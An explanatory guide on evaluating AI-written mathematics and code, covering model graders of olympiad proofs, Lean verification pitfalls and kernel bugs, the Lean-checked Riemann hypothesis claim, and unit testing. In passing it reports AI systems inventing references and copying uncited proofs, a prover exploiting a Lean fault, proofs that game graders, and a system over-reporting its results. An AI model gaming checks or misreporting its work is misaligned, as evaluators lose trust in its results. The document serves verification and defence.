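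Giving the right number of points is harder. Ma and colleagues used ProofBench to develop a grader, ProofGrader, in which o3 reads the problem, the reference solution, the marking scheme and the proof. It marks each proof five times and takes the median as the score. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.926 points on average. About 78% were within one point of the experts' marks, while pairs of experts were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

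The team read 50 of the proofs that ProofGrader had misgraded. It gave too many points to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated machinery, even when their central claims were false. It also treated fatal errors as small gaps in the justification. When it gave too few points, it had often deducted twice for the same flaw, penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, or required justification for trivial steps.

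In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. They chose a target mark at random and added errors that would reduce the score to that mark, such as a lemma applied without justification. Two experts marked the resulting 48 flawed solutions. They gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.76.

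All 14 models scored below 0.70, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best model scored 0.53. With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little, but the drop without a reference is large. The planted errors are probably harder to notice than a model's own, because the surrounding text is a polished expert proof. A grader's result on this set may therefore understate how well it marks ordinary responses. The result is more relevant to proofs written to deceive the grader, or proofs that a model has learned to write because they pass.

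Model graders also pass many university-level proofs that experts fail. Gonzalez and colleagues had seven models grade the QEDBench proofs and counted a score of 0.9 or more as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader in the study, still passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed.

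That figure is a share of the flawed proofs, not of all verdicts, so it conflicts less than it seems to with the near-human result from *The Open Proof Corpus*. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate of 74.1%, together with its false acceptance rate, implies that it rejected about 9% of the good proofs and that some 82% of its verdicts were right overall. The remaining gap between 82% and 90% may reflect the harder subject matter.

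The size and direction of the errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. DeepSeek-V3's largest inflation in any subject was 0.20, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.18. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 marked 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 marked 0.15 below. These two graders did not accept routine steps in standard integrals without a full derivation, although the experts did. A fixed correction would not fix a grader that scores too high in one subject and too low in another.

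### Why agreement on averages is not enough

Many papers validate a grader by comparing average scores. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* compares human experts with an automatic grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and grading guidelines. Both marked 840 proofs that 14 public models wrote for the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench, which are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The correlation between the experts' average score for each model and the automatic grader's was 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. On 170 internal Google systems, it was 0.87.

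These correlations show that the grader can rank models of very different strength, but they are much weaker evidence that any single mark is accurate. In a separate test by the same team, models sorted 1,000 solutions into four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. The best model, o3, chose the experts' category 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The researchers attribute the difference between the two results partly to averaging over 30 problems, which cancels many individual errors, and partly to the models in the second test having neither a reference solution nor guidelines. They recommend using their automatic grader alongside human checks when individual marks matter.

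DeepSeek-V3's grading errors on QEDBench partly cancelled out. Its pass rate of 72.2% was the closest of the seven graders to the experts' 67.7%, but it accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the good ones, more than any other grader. Out of 100 proofs, it wrongly accepted about 13 and wrongly rejected about 8, so about 21 of its verdicts were wrong even though its pass rate was off by less than 5 points.

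In an even clearer case, Wen and colleagues had several models solve 35 olympiad problems, and four model graders and human experts marked the solutions. The table shows the percentage score each grader gave three of the solvers.

| Solver | Llama 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Average of the four | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.2 | 41.6 | 31.4 | 38.7 | 46.0 | 46.8 |
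| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.7 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 53.5 | 73.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-5 | 98.1 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 82.1 | 87.1 | 76.8 |

The four automatic graders' scores for Claude Opus 4.5 range from 31.4% to 72.2%, but their average is within a point of the experts' figure. An evaluator who saw only the two averages would conclude that the automatic grading was excellent.

A model grader that reports the same percentage as the experts may still have accepted different proofs, so the evaluator needs to compare the verdicts proof by proof. Averaging several graders doesn't remove an error that they share. All four model graders scored GPT-5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while the experts ranked Gemini 3 Pro higher. The experts' ranking is also uncertain, because with 35 problems their figures have standard errors of 5 to 7 points. None of the four graders was a frontier reasoning model, and stronger ones might have agreed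 more closely with the experts.

### What improves a model grader

According to Ma and colleagues, the choice of model matters most, followed by the materials the grader receives. They tested six models with four sets of materials. This table shows the average error, in points out of 7, for two of the models.

| Materials | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 1.68 | 2.84 |
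| With reference solution | 1.33 | 2.74 |
| With marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| With both | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme accounts for most of the improvement. Without any materials, o3 scored weak proofs (those that experts marked from 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too high. The researchers suggest that a grader without a scheme or reference cannot judge how much progress a failed attempt made.

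This would also explain why reference solutions did little in *The Open Proof Corpus*, where graders only had to decide whether a proof was correct. Adding the reference changed their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, with no significant gains. A grader can find an invalid step without knowing the intended solution, but it can't easily tell whether an incomplete proof deserves 1 point or 4. A reference can even confuse a weak grader. Ospanov and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the experts without the extra materials.

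A marking scheme brings a model's marks closer to those of human experts partly because the experts use the same scheme. When Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' schemes with newly generated ones, o3's marks moved further from the experts'. The new schemes may have been just as reasonable but divided the points differently. The error of 0.926 therefore applies to a grader that uses the same scheme as the people it is compared with.

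Grading each proof several times helps a little, mainly by making the marks more stable, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. On ProofBench, the average error of a single o3 run was 0.98, and taking the median of five runs reduced it to 0.93.

Changing the grader's instructions has mixed effects. A strict prompt that told the grader to penalize any departure from the scheme reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error from 1.34 to 1.23 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.10. o3, the stronger model, was better at recognizing valid alternatives when the prompt allowed them. Asking a model to list the errors before choosing a mark helped o4-mini but hurt o3. Having the model then criticize its own assessment made little difference.

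*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared a strict and a lenient grading prompt on 28 students' answers to a seven-question undergraduate exam in discrete mathematics. With the strict prompt, the models often withheld credit for partly correct reasoning. With the lenient prompt, all six model configurations gave marks closer to the human marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exam totals, for example, differed from the human totals by 8.0 points on average instead of 12.7. But the correlation between its totals and the human ones fell from 0.58 to 0.34, so it became worse at distinguishing strong students from weak ones, which the average error alone doesn't show.

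Gonzalez and colleagues found that a more demanding rubric barely changed how GPT-5.2 Pro graded proofs. The first rubric allowed steps that an expert would consider obvious, and the more demanding one penalized advanced theorems used without a derivation. The model's correlation with the experts was 0.69 under the first and 0.67 under the second. The experts had used only the first rubric, so a model that followed the second closely should have agreed with them noticeably less. Evaluators who add a special rule to a rubric should therefore test the grader on proofs that break that rule.

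Ospanov and colleagues had the model write a justification for each of the eight possible marks and then rate how fair each justification was. An algorithm directed further ratings towards the marks that looked most promising or most uncertain. Compared with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings with ProofGrader's prompt, this raised the agreement statistic from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B. It made no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already at 0.66. The method needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot be used on problems that nobody has solved. Using a reward model to pick the best of the 16 gradings generally did no better than the majority vote.

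### Choosing the best of several proofs

Ma and colleagues also tested how well graders choose the best of several proofs, using 16 expert-marked proofs by o3 for each of 29 problems. The proofs that ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7. Always choosing the best available proof would have averaged 4.62. A grader that returned only "correct" or "incorrect" scored 2.48, because it could not rank the proofs within each group.

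*The Open Proof Corpus* includes a similar experiment with eight proofs per problem, in which o4-mini both wrote and graded the proofs. A randomly chosen proof was correct 26% of the time. Selecting by a verdict or a score raised this to at most 36%, and comparing the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. Ma and colleagues instead found that ProofGrader's scores beat tournaments. The most likely explanation is that ProofGrader's marking scheme gives it a fixed standard for each problem. Without a marking scheme, a grader can still judge which of two proofs is better, even if it cannot judge how many points either deserves.

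Models may also misjudge their own work. In the corpus, three of four models were least accurate on proofs they had written themselves. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overmarked its own proofs by 1.42 points on average, while o3 slightly undermarked its own. After adjusting for proof quality and grader strictness, Gonzalez and colleagues found that graders had almost no preference for proofs from their own model family. The evidence on favouritism is mixed, but using a different model as grader is an easy precaution.

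### Refereeing research mathematics

Graders can prepare a grading scheme for competition problems from their known solutions, but research problems usually have none. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, therefore uses problems that researchers have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes the project's second round, whose results appeared on 10 June 2026.

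Ten researchers from different specialities each contributed a problem from their own work. The organizers themselves ran four AI systems on the problems, without human help. In a trial round in February, anyone could submit solutions, and the organizers didn't officially verify the results and couldn't rule out human assistance. For the second round, mathematicians anonymously vetted answers in their own fields. This took 30 referees for at most 40 answers, one from each system on each problem.

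The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six problems. It used ChatGPT to write solutions and a panel of three chatbots to check and improve them. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, used on its own, came third. The rules allowed only publicly available models, so the scores measure what the public could use in June 2026, not the strongest systems of the time.

Three of the problems went unsolved by every system. The ETH team found two kinds of failure. Some attempts lacked one unexpected idea that the human proof used to close the last gap. Others had the right plan but did not work out all the details. These attempts might earn very different marks on a 0 to 7 scale, but a mathematician who wants to rely on the theorem cannot use any of them.

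The referees also found problems that a verdict on correctness would miss. The systems invented facts and references, even when told to check their references. Several solved the second problem by adapting a published proof of a similar result. In places they copied its notation and its phrases line by line, and they never cited it. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, called the lack of citations "egregious". A machine-checked proof would settle whether each step is valid, but a referee must still judge whether the work is new and credits its sources.

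## Checking a proof written in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, as in this small example:

```lean
theorem down_and_up (n : ℕ) (h : 0 < n) : n - 1 + 1 = n := by
  omega
```

The first line states that for any natural number `n` greater than zero, subtracting 1 and then adding 1 gives `n` again. The proof comes after `:= by`. Here it is a single tactic, `omega`, a program that looks for proofs of simple facts about whole numbers.

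A tactic may contain bugs, so it must produce a full proof in Lean's basic logic, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that proof. According to Lean's language reference, the kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in a tactic does not let a false theorem through.

Most Lean proofs also use Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines of definitions and theorems that human experts review. Lean has three standard axioms, which are assumptions that the kernel accepts without proof. One of them allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. Authors can declare further axioms, including false ones, and can write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then gives a warning but lets later theorems rely on the unproved one.

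"Checked in Lean" can therefore mean several things. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. The following month Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained how to interpret such code in a post on his blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He suggested four questions: Does the Lean statement mean the same as the theorem on paper? Can Lean build the code without errors? Does the code contain a finished proof of that statement? And does the proof depend on a kernel bug?

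### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but nothing in Lean records what the author meant. A small mistake in translating the intended statement into Lean can make it false, trivially true or easier to prove than intended.

Suppose the translator of the example above leaves out the assumption that `n` is greater than zero. On paper the assumption is unnecessary, because 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The left side is then 1, so the statement is false at `n` = 0 and nobody can prove it. Lean also assigns values to operations that mathematicians leave undefined, such as 2/0, which it defines as 0.

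Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is a whole number of at least 3. If a translator lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, the statement is false, because all three can be 0. It still compiles, because Lean accepts a false statement as long as nobody offers a proof of it.

Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a problem concerns a real number *x* strictly between 0 and 1, but the translator declares *x* to be a natural number. No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof that *x* = 17. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a real case in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. The statement described the smallest period of a sequence by requiring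 that no smaller number be a period. Zero is trivially a period of every sequence, so nothing could meet the requirement.

A translator can also drop a condition that the answer has to satisfy. For example, a classical theorem states that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In Lean, this could be written `∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p > N, p.Prime ∧ p % 4 = 3`. Without `p.Prime`, the statement is only that infinitely many whole numbers leave that remainder, which is obvious from the list 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI prover, solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than Erdős intended. No one had noticed the mistake until the prover found a trivial proof.

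An expert can usually spot such errors quickly if Mathlib already defines everything in the statement. If it doesn't, the reader must check the new definitions too. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them. He considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement the strongest evidence that it is right. A wrong definition would probably have left a group off the list and made the theorem false. This reasoning does not rule out errors that make a theorem easier to prove.

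### How often benchmark statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for known hazards in Lean benchmarks, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero, and ran them on 13 released versions of five widely used benchmarks. The programs produced 4,833 findings and mechanically certified 398 of them as faults, for instance with a counterexample. The other findings are warnings, some of them false alarms, and the 13 versions overlap, so neither number gives an error rate. More than half of the certified faults (208) were in ProverBench, where the programs also flagged 199 uses of an axiom or an unproved placeholder.

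To measure the effect on scores, the researchers chose 20 problems with certified faults and corrected the statements by hand. Two small AI provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible. One solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Impossible problems therefore lower scores, but by less than their number suggests, because these provers couldn't solve most of the corrected versions either. Statements that are too easy raise scores. Pass rates on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, fell when the researchers replaced weakened statements with human-corrected ones. These effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible total score isn't evidence that the individual statements are sound.

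Language models can help find mismatches in meaning that a fixed program misses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to check 92 problems for six kinds of error. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 0.91 but a precision of only 0.24, so about three of every four alarms were false. Because the test set came largely from known reports of errors, precision would probably be lower on a cleaner benchmark. The model is therefore useful for choosing which statements an expert should read, but not for deciding which ones to change.

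Expert translators also make mistakes. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers from that journal. They reviewed every statement by hand, then had two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, audit the results. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, which the team corrected before release.

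In seven other cases, the translation was faithful but the published theorem lacked an assumption. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which is zero when ℓ = 1, so the theorem needs to assume that ℓ is at least 2. The experts who read the paper would have taken this for granted. The audits show that the models can find errors that experts miss. Browning and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the models raised, so the amount of expert time spent on them is unknown.

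Errors also keep turning up after release. By October 2026, the maintainers of Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations. Some statements may have needed more than one fix, so the number of wrong statements may be lower than 511.

Benchmark designers can prevent some of these problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off a Lean setting that silently adds a declaration when a translator mistypes a variable's name. They also advise against using `sorry` for the open problems, because a prover could then cite the unproved statement as a known fact. The keyword `proof_wanted` displays the statement without making it available to other proofs. People who publish scores should also name the exact benchmark version, since several versions of the same set are in circulation.

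### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project runs Lean on all its files, building every definition and checking every proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks for a complete project instead of a single file, because Lean and Mathlib change often and the project records which versions the code needs. The build must also include the file with the main theorem. Otherwise, Lean can finish without errors but never check the theorem's proof.

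Compiling a large Lean project takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He had put the code in a sandbox on his own machine, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, because Lean files can run programs while they compile and a malicious file could delete the user's files.

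A successful build is weak evidence on its own, because an unfinished proof can compile. Lean gives a warning for `sorry`, not an error.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Lean's command `#print axioms theorem_name` lists every axiom that the theorem's proof uses, including those it inherits from other theorems. A finished proof uses at most the three standard axioms. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof has a gap, perhaps in a lemma in another file. If any other nonstandard axiom appears, the proof establishes the theorem only if that axiom is true.

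Evaluators have to decide whether to accept proofs that use the tactic `native_decide`. The tactic runs compiled code, which is fast but makes the proof depend on Lean's whole compiler being correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise evaluators to forbid or restrict it, because compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Vals AI at first rejected such proofs in its *ProofBench* (2026) and then reversed its decision. It concluded that it had been enforcing an unstated rule, since its instructions forbade only new axioms. The reversal changed seven models' results by one problem each. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such computation, so the same instructions might now rule the tactic out.

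The list of axioms does not reveal whether the theorem means what it appears to mean. Lean lets authors redefine notation, so a file could display Fermat's Last Theorem while the plus sign stands for some other operation. Lean's developers therefore provide a tool called comparator. The evaluator writes a challenge file that contains the correct statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof as plain data. It then checks that

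- the two statements match exactly, along with every definition they use,
- the proof uses only the permitted axioms, and
- the kernel, or several kernels, accept the proof.

The Lean manual's guide to validating a proof recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. The evaluator still has to make sure the challenge file is correct, because comparator cannot detect errors in it.

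A success message from Lean is not enough to confirm a proof. In older versions, one tactic could, under certain conditions, report success even though no finished theorem had passed the kernel, and the usual warning about an unfinished proof did not appear. Ammanamanchi and colleagues trace at least three benchmark solutions by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover from 2025, to this fault, which Lean's developers have since fixed. The researchers recommend that evaluators use patched versions and inspect the list of axioms, especially when they use Lean's results to train a model.

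### Does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel?

If the kernel has a bug, a false theorem can pass every check described so far. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 always leads to 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. But the kernel had failed to check part of a definition, as Lean's chief architect explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report.

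Evaluators can guard against such bugs by checking the proof again with a kernel that someone else wrote, preferably in a different programming language. This failed in the Collatz case, where a second kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof because the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with an OpenAI security model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes show that the two kernels often fail in different places, which is why a second one is useful, but they were found by a deliberate search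 and are not examples of a false theorem that had fooled anyone.

Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command runs them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of its own consistency. Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof, supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Lean's official kernel has checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. A fault in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also produced a Rust version, con-ron. The same compiler fault is very unlikely to affect both.

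It is unclear how often AI provers would exploit a kernel bug. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The DeepSeek proofs relied on a fault outside the kernel, which the model may have found by chance. Training could still reinforce an exploit found that way. Running more kernels takes little compute, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. Much larger projects are harder to check. One has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura writes that the current method will not work for the billion-line libraries some people are already proposing.

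### Scores on Lean benchmarks

Vals AI's ProofBench, which is unrelated to the ProofBench of 435 marked proofs, gives a model 100 theorems to prove from graduate and advanced undergraduate mathematics. Each theorem is stated in both English and Lean. The model can search Mathlib and test its code for up to 40 turns, and it may submit one proof. By 29 October 2026, three Claude models and a specialized system called AlephProver had scored 100%, and four more models had scored 99%, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

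Perfect scores also show that none of the benchmark's 100 statements is impossible to prove, unlike the 20 that Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired. Some could still be easier than their English versions. To prevent this, Vals AI had experts write the Lean statements and others review them.

Low scores are harder to interpret. DeepSeek V4 scored only 16%, mainly because it usually kept working until it ran out of turns, without submitting anything. It proved nearly everything it did submit. AlephProver's first run shows why it helps to check a system's self-reported results. The system reported 100 proofs, but one had a gap, and Vals AI recorded 99.

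Newer benchmarks use research mathematics. By 2 October, the best system had proved 40 of the 50 theorems that Browning and colleagues translated. Teams used different amounts of computing power and human help, so these results cannot be used to compare systems fairly. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) presents 341 tasks in which an agent receives a written proof and must also build the definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. Success depended more on the ability to supply this missing material than on the area of mathematics.

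### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean with no comments. There was no paper to referee, so checking the proof depended on Buzzard's four questions.

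The first question was unusually easy to answer, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had described it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. The definition requires every complex number *s* at which the zeta function is zero to have real part 1/2, apart from the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes *s* = 1, where the function has no value on paper, because a function in Lean must return a value everywhere.

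Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, answered the second question within hours (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He compiled all 175,187 files without errors and confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. Dozens of other people later compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.

For the third question, Sutherland found that the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib, and two separate tools, comparator and a similar function in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

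For the fourth, Sutherland and other volunteers ran five kernels:

| Kernel | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Every file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | The full exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The full exported proof | Accepted in about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every file separately | Accepted all, five of them only after a step limit was raised |
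| con-ron | The full exported proof | Accepted, although an older version could not process it |

The lean4lean kernel reached its step limit, and the older con-ron could not process the proof. Neither accepted or rejected the proof, so no two kernels disagreed.

On 21 November, the volunteers published a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They certified that the theorem's statement and proof were correct and expressed "full confidence" in the result. They listed Lean's official kernel among those that had checked the exported proof. Maier reports that this kernel had not finished checking the export by the next morning, although it had already accepted every file separately. The discrepancy matters little because other kernels had accepted the whole export.

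Sutherland notes that the release also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for a broader claim.

The checks don't explain the argument. Maier reports that nobody can explain the whole proof, including Alpöge, who wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. A prose version that he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it. Torres's survey of the reactions, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. This doesn't matter to an evaluator who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who hopes to use the methods on another problem has little to work with so far.

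Torres also describes a 940-page draft of an attempted proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement, when one expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

### Grading informal answers by translating them into Lean

Most models write their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. An evaluator can have another model translate such a proof into Lean and then run the checks above. This is a good way to find out whether the theorem is true, but a less reliable way to grade the written proof.

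*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, the translator starts from a correct formal statement and looks for any proof of it that Lean accepts, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, the translator must preserve the meaning of every definition and step in the written proof. The second task is much harder, but it is the only one that tests the written argument.

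The flawed proof that 24 divides *n*³ − *n* for odd *n*, from the section on written proofs, illustrates the difference. Its invalid step is the inference that 8 divides *n*³ − *n* because 4 and 2 both do. A translator can prove divisibility by 8 in another way, for instance by checking the four possible odd remainders modulo 8. Lean then accepts the theorem, even though the original proof is wrong. To catch the error, the translator must state the inference as a separate claim, that any number divisible by both 4 and 2 is divisible by 8. Lean can refute this claim with the number 4.

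OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, and supplied a Lean proof with it. Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) nevertheless lists a Navier–Stokes breakdown theorem among formally proved results. The two positions are compatible, because a valid Lean proof can establish a theorem without confirming the written argument.

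Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore do it for every text, but people can still translate a particular proof and ask its author what an ambiguous phrase means. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026), a mathematician describes using AI to translate his own papers into Lean. An author who does this knows which theorem he meant and can compare it with the translation.

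The Lean code that comes with a paper sometimes omits the paper's main theorem. Buzzard estimates that this is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. A grader that passed every paper with working Lean code would accept all of these without checking their main results.

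An evaluator who uses translation can therefore interpret the outcome as follows.

| Outcome | What it means for the written answer |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of the right statement | The theorem is true, but the written proof may still be flawed |
| Lean accepts a proof that follows the written one step by step | The written proof is sound, if each step has kept its meaning |
| Lean accepts a proof of a different statement | The main claim remains unchecked |
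| Lean accepts a proof that the statement is false | The theorem is false, or the translation is wrong |
| The translator finds no proof | There is no verdict, because the written proof or the translator may be at fault |

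## Testing a self-contained program

A self-contained program is a function or short script that runs without the rest of a larger project. Solutions to programming competition problems are a common example. Evaluators usually grade such a program with unit tests, each of which runs it on one input and checks the output. Suppose a user asks for a Python function that decides whether a whole number is prime, and a model returns this:

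```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
    for p in (2, 3, 5, 7):
        if n % p == 0:
            return n == p
    return True
```

The function classifies a number from 2 upwards as prime if it is 2, 3, 5 or 7, or if it is not divisible by any of them. This is right for every *n* from 2 to 120, because every composite number below 121 has a prime factor of 7 or less. The first error comes at 121, which is 11 × 11. An evaluator could test every number from 2 to 120, and the function would pass all 119 tests.

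### Running the tests

The evaluator starts with a specification of what the program must do, which inputs it must handle and how it receives them. For the prime checker, the specification should cover negative numbers and the largest possible *n*. Liu, Xia and colleagues found in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) that benchmark descriptions often leave such points open, so a capable model can fail by reading the task differently from the test writer. They wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, a widely used set of short Python problems.

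A program with a correct algorithm can still fail a test if it isn't in the form the harness expects. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), models trained to write fast programs began to leave out the class wrappers that some harnesses need to call a solution.

The harness then runs the program in a sandbox, where the program cannot read the expected outputs. Isolation also makes timing more reliable. When Chambon and colleagues retimed unchanged programs on the machines they used for training, each program's speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average. On a separate cluster that isolated each run, the ranking moved by about 3 points between measurements.

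The model may see a few example tests, but the evaluator hides the tests used for grading, because a program can pass visible tests by storing their answers. A program must usually pass every hidden test to count as correct.

Time and memory limits stop programs that never finish and enforce efficiency where the task requires it. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) allows one second per test. A program that runs close to the limit, or that uses random numbers, may pass one run and fail the next, so the evaluator should run it several times and investigate if the verdict changes. Recording timeouts separately from wrong outputs also helps, since a busy machine can cause timeouts but rarely causes wrong outputs.

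### Making and strengthening the tests

*AutoCode* (2025) describes a system that prepares competition problems and builds their tests from all small inputs, random and extreme inputs, and inputs designed to make slow programs run out of time. For the prime checker, an evaluator might test every number from 0 to 200, then random numbers up to a billion, then the prime 1,000,000,007. A program that tries every smaller number as a divisor would need about a billion steps for that last input. Edge cases like these catch only the mistakes that the test writer thought of.

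Random inputs can catch other mistakes, but the chance depends on the range they are drawn from. The faulty function is wrong on 63 of the numbers up to 1,000, so 20 random inputs from that range have a 73% chance of exposing the fault. It is wrong on about 15% of the numbers up to a million, which raises the chance to 96%. Thousands of random tests would probably miss a fault that affects one input in a million.

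Each random input needs an expected output, which usually comes from a trusted solution. Running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs is called differential testing. It cannot expose a mistake that both programs share, and if the trusted solution is faulty, a correct program can be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One was supposed to recognize valid dates but rejected 31 December 1999 because its author had left out a pair of brackets.

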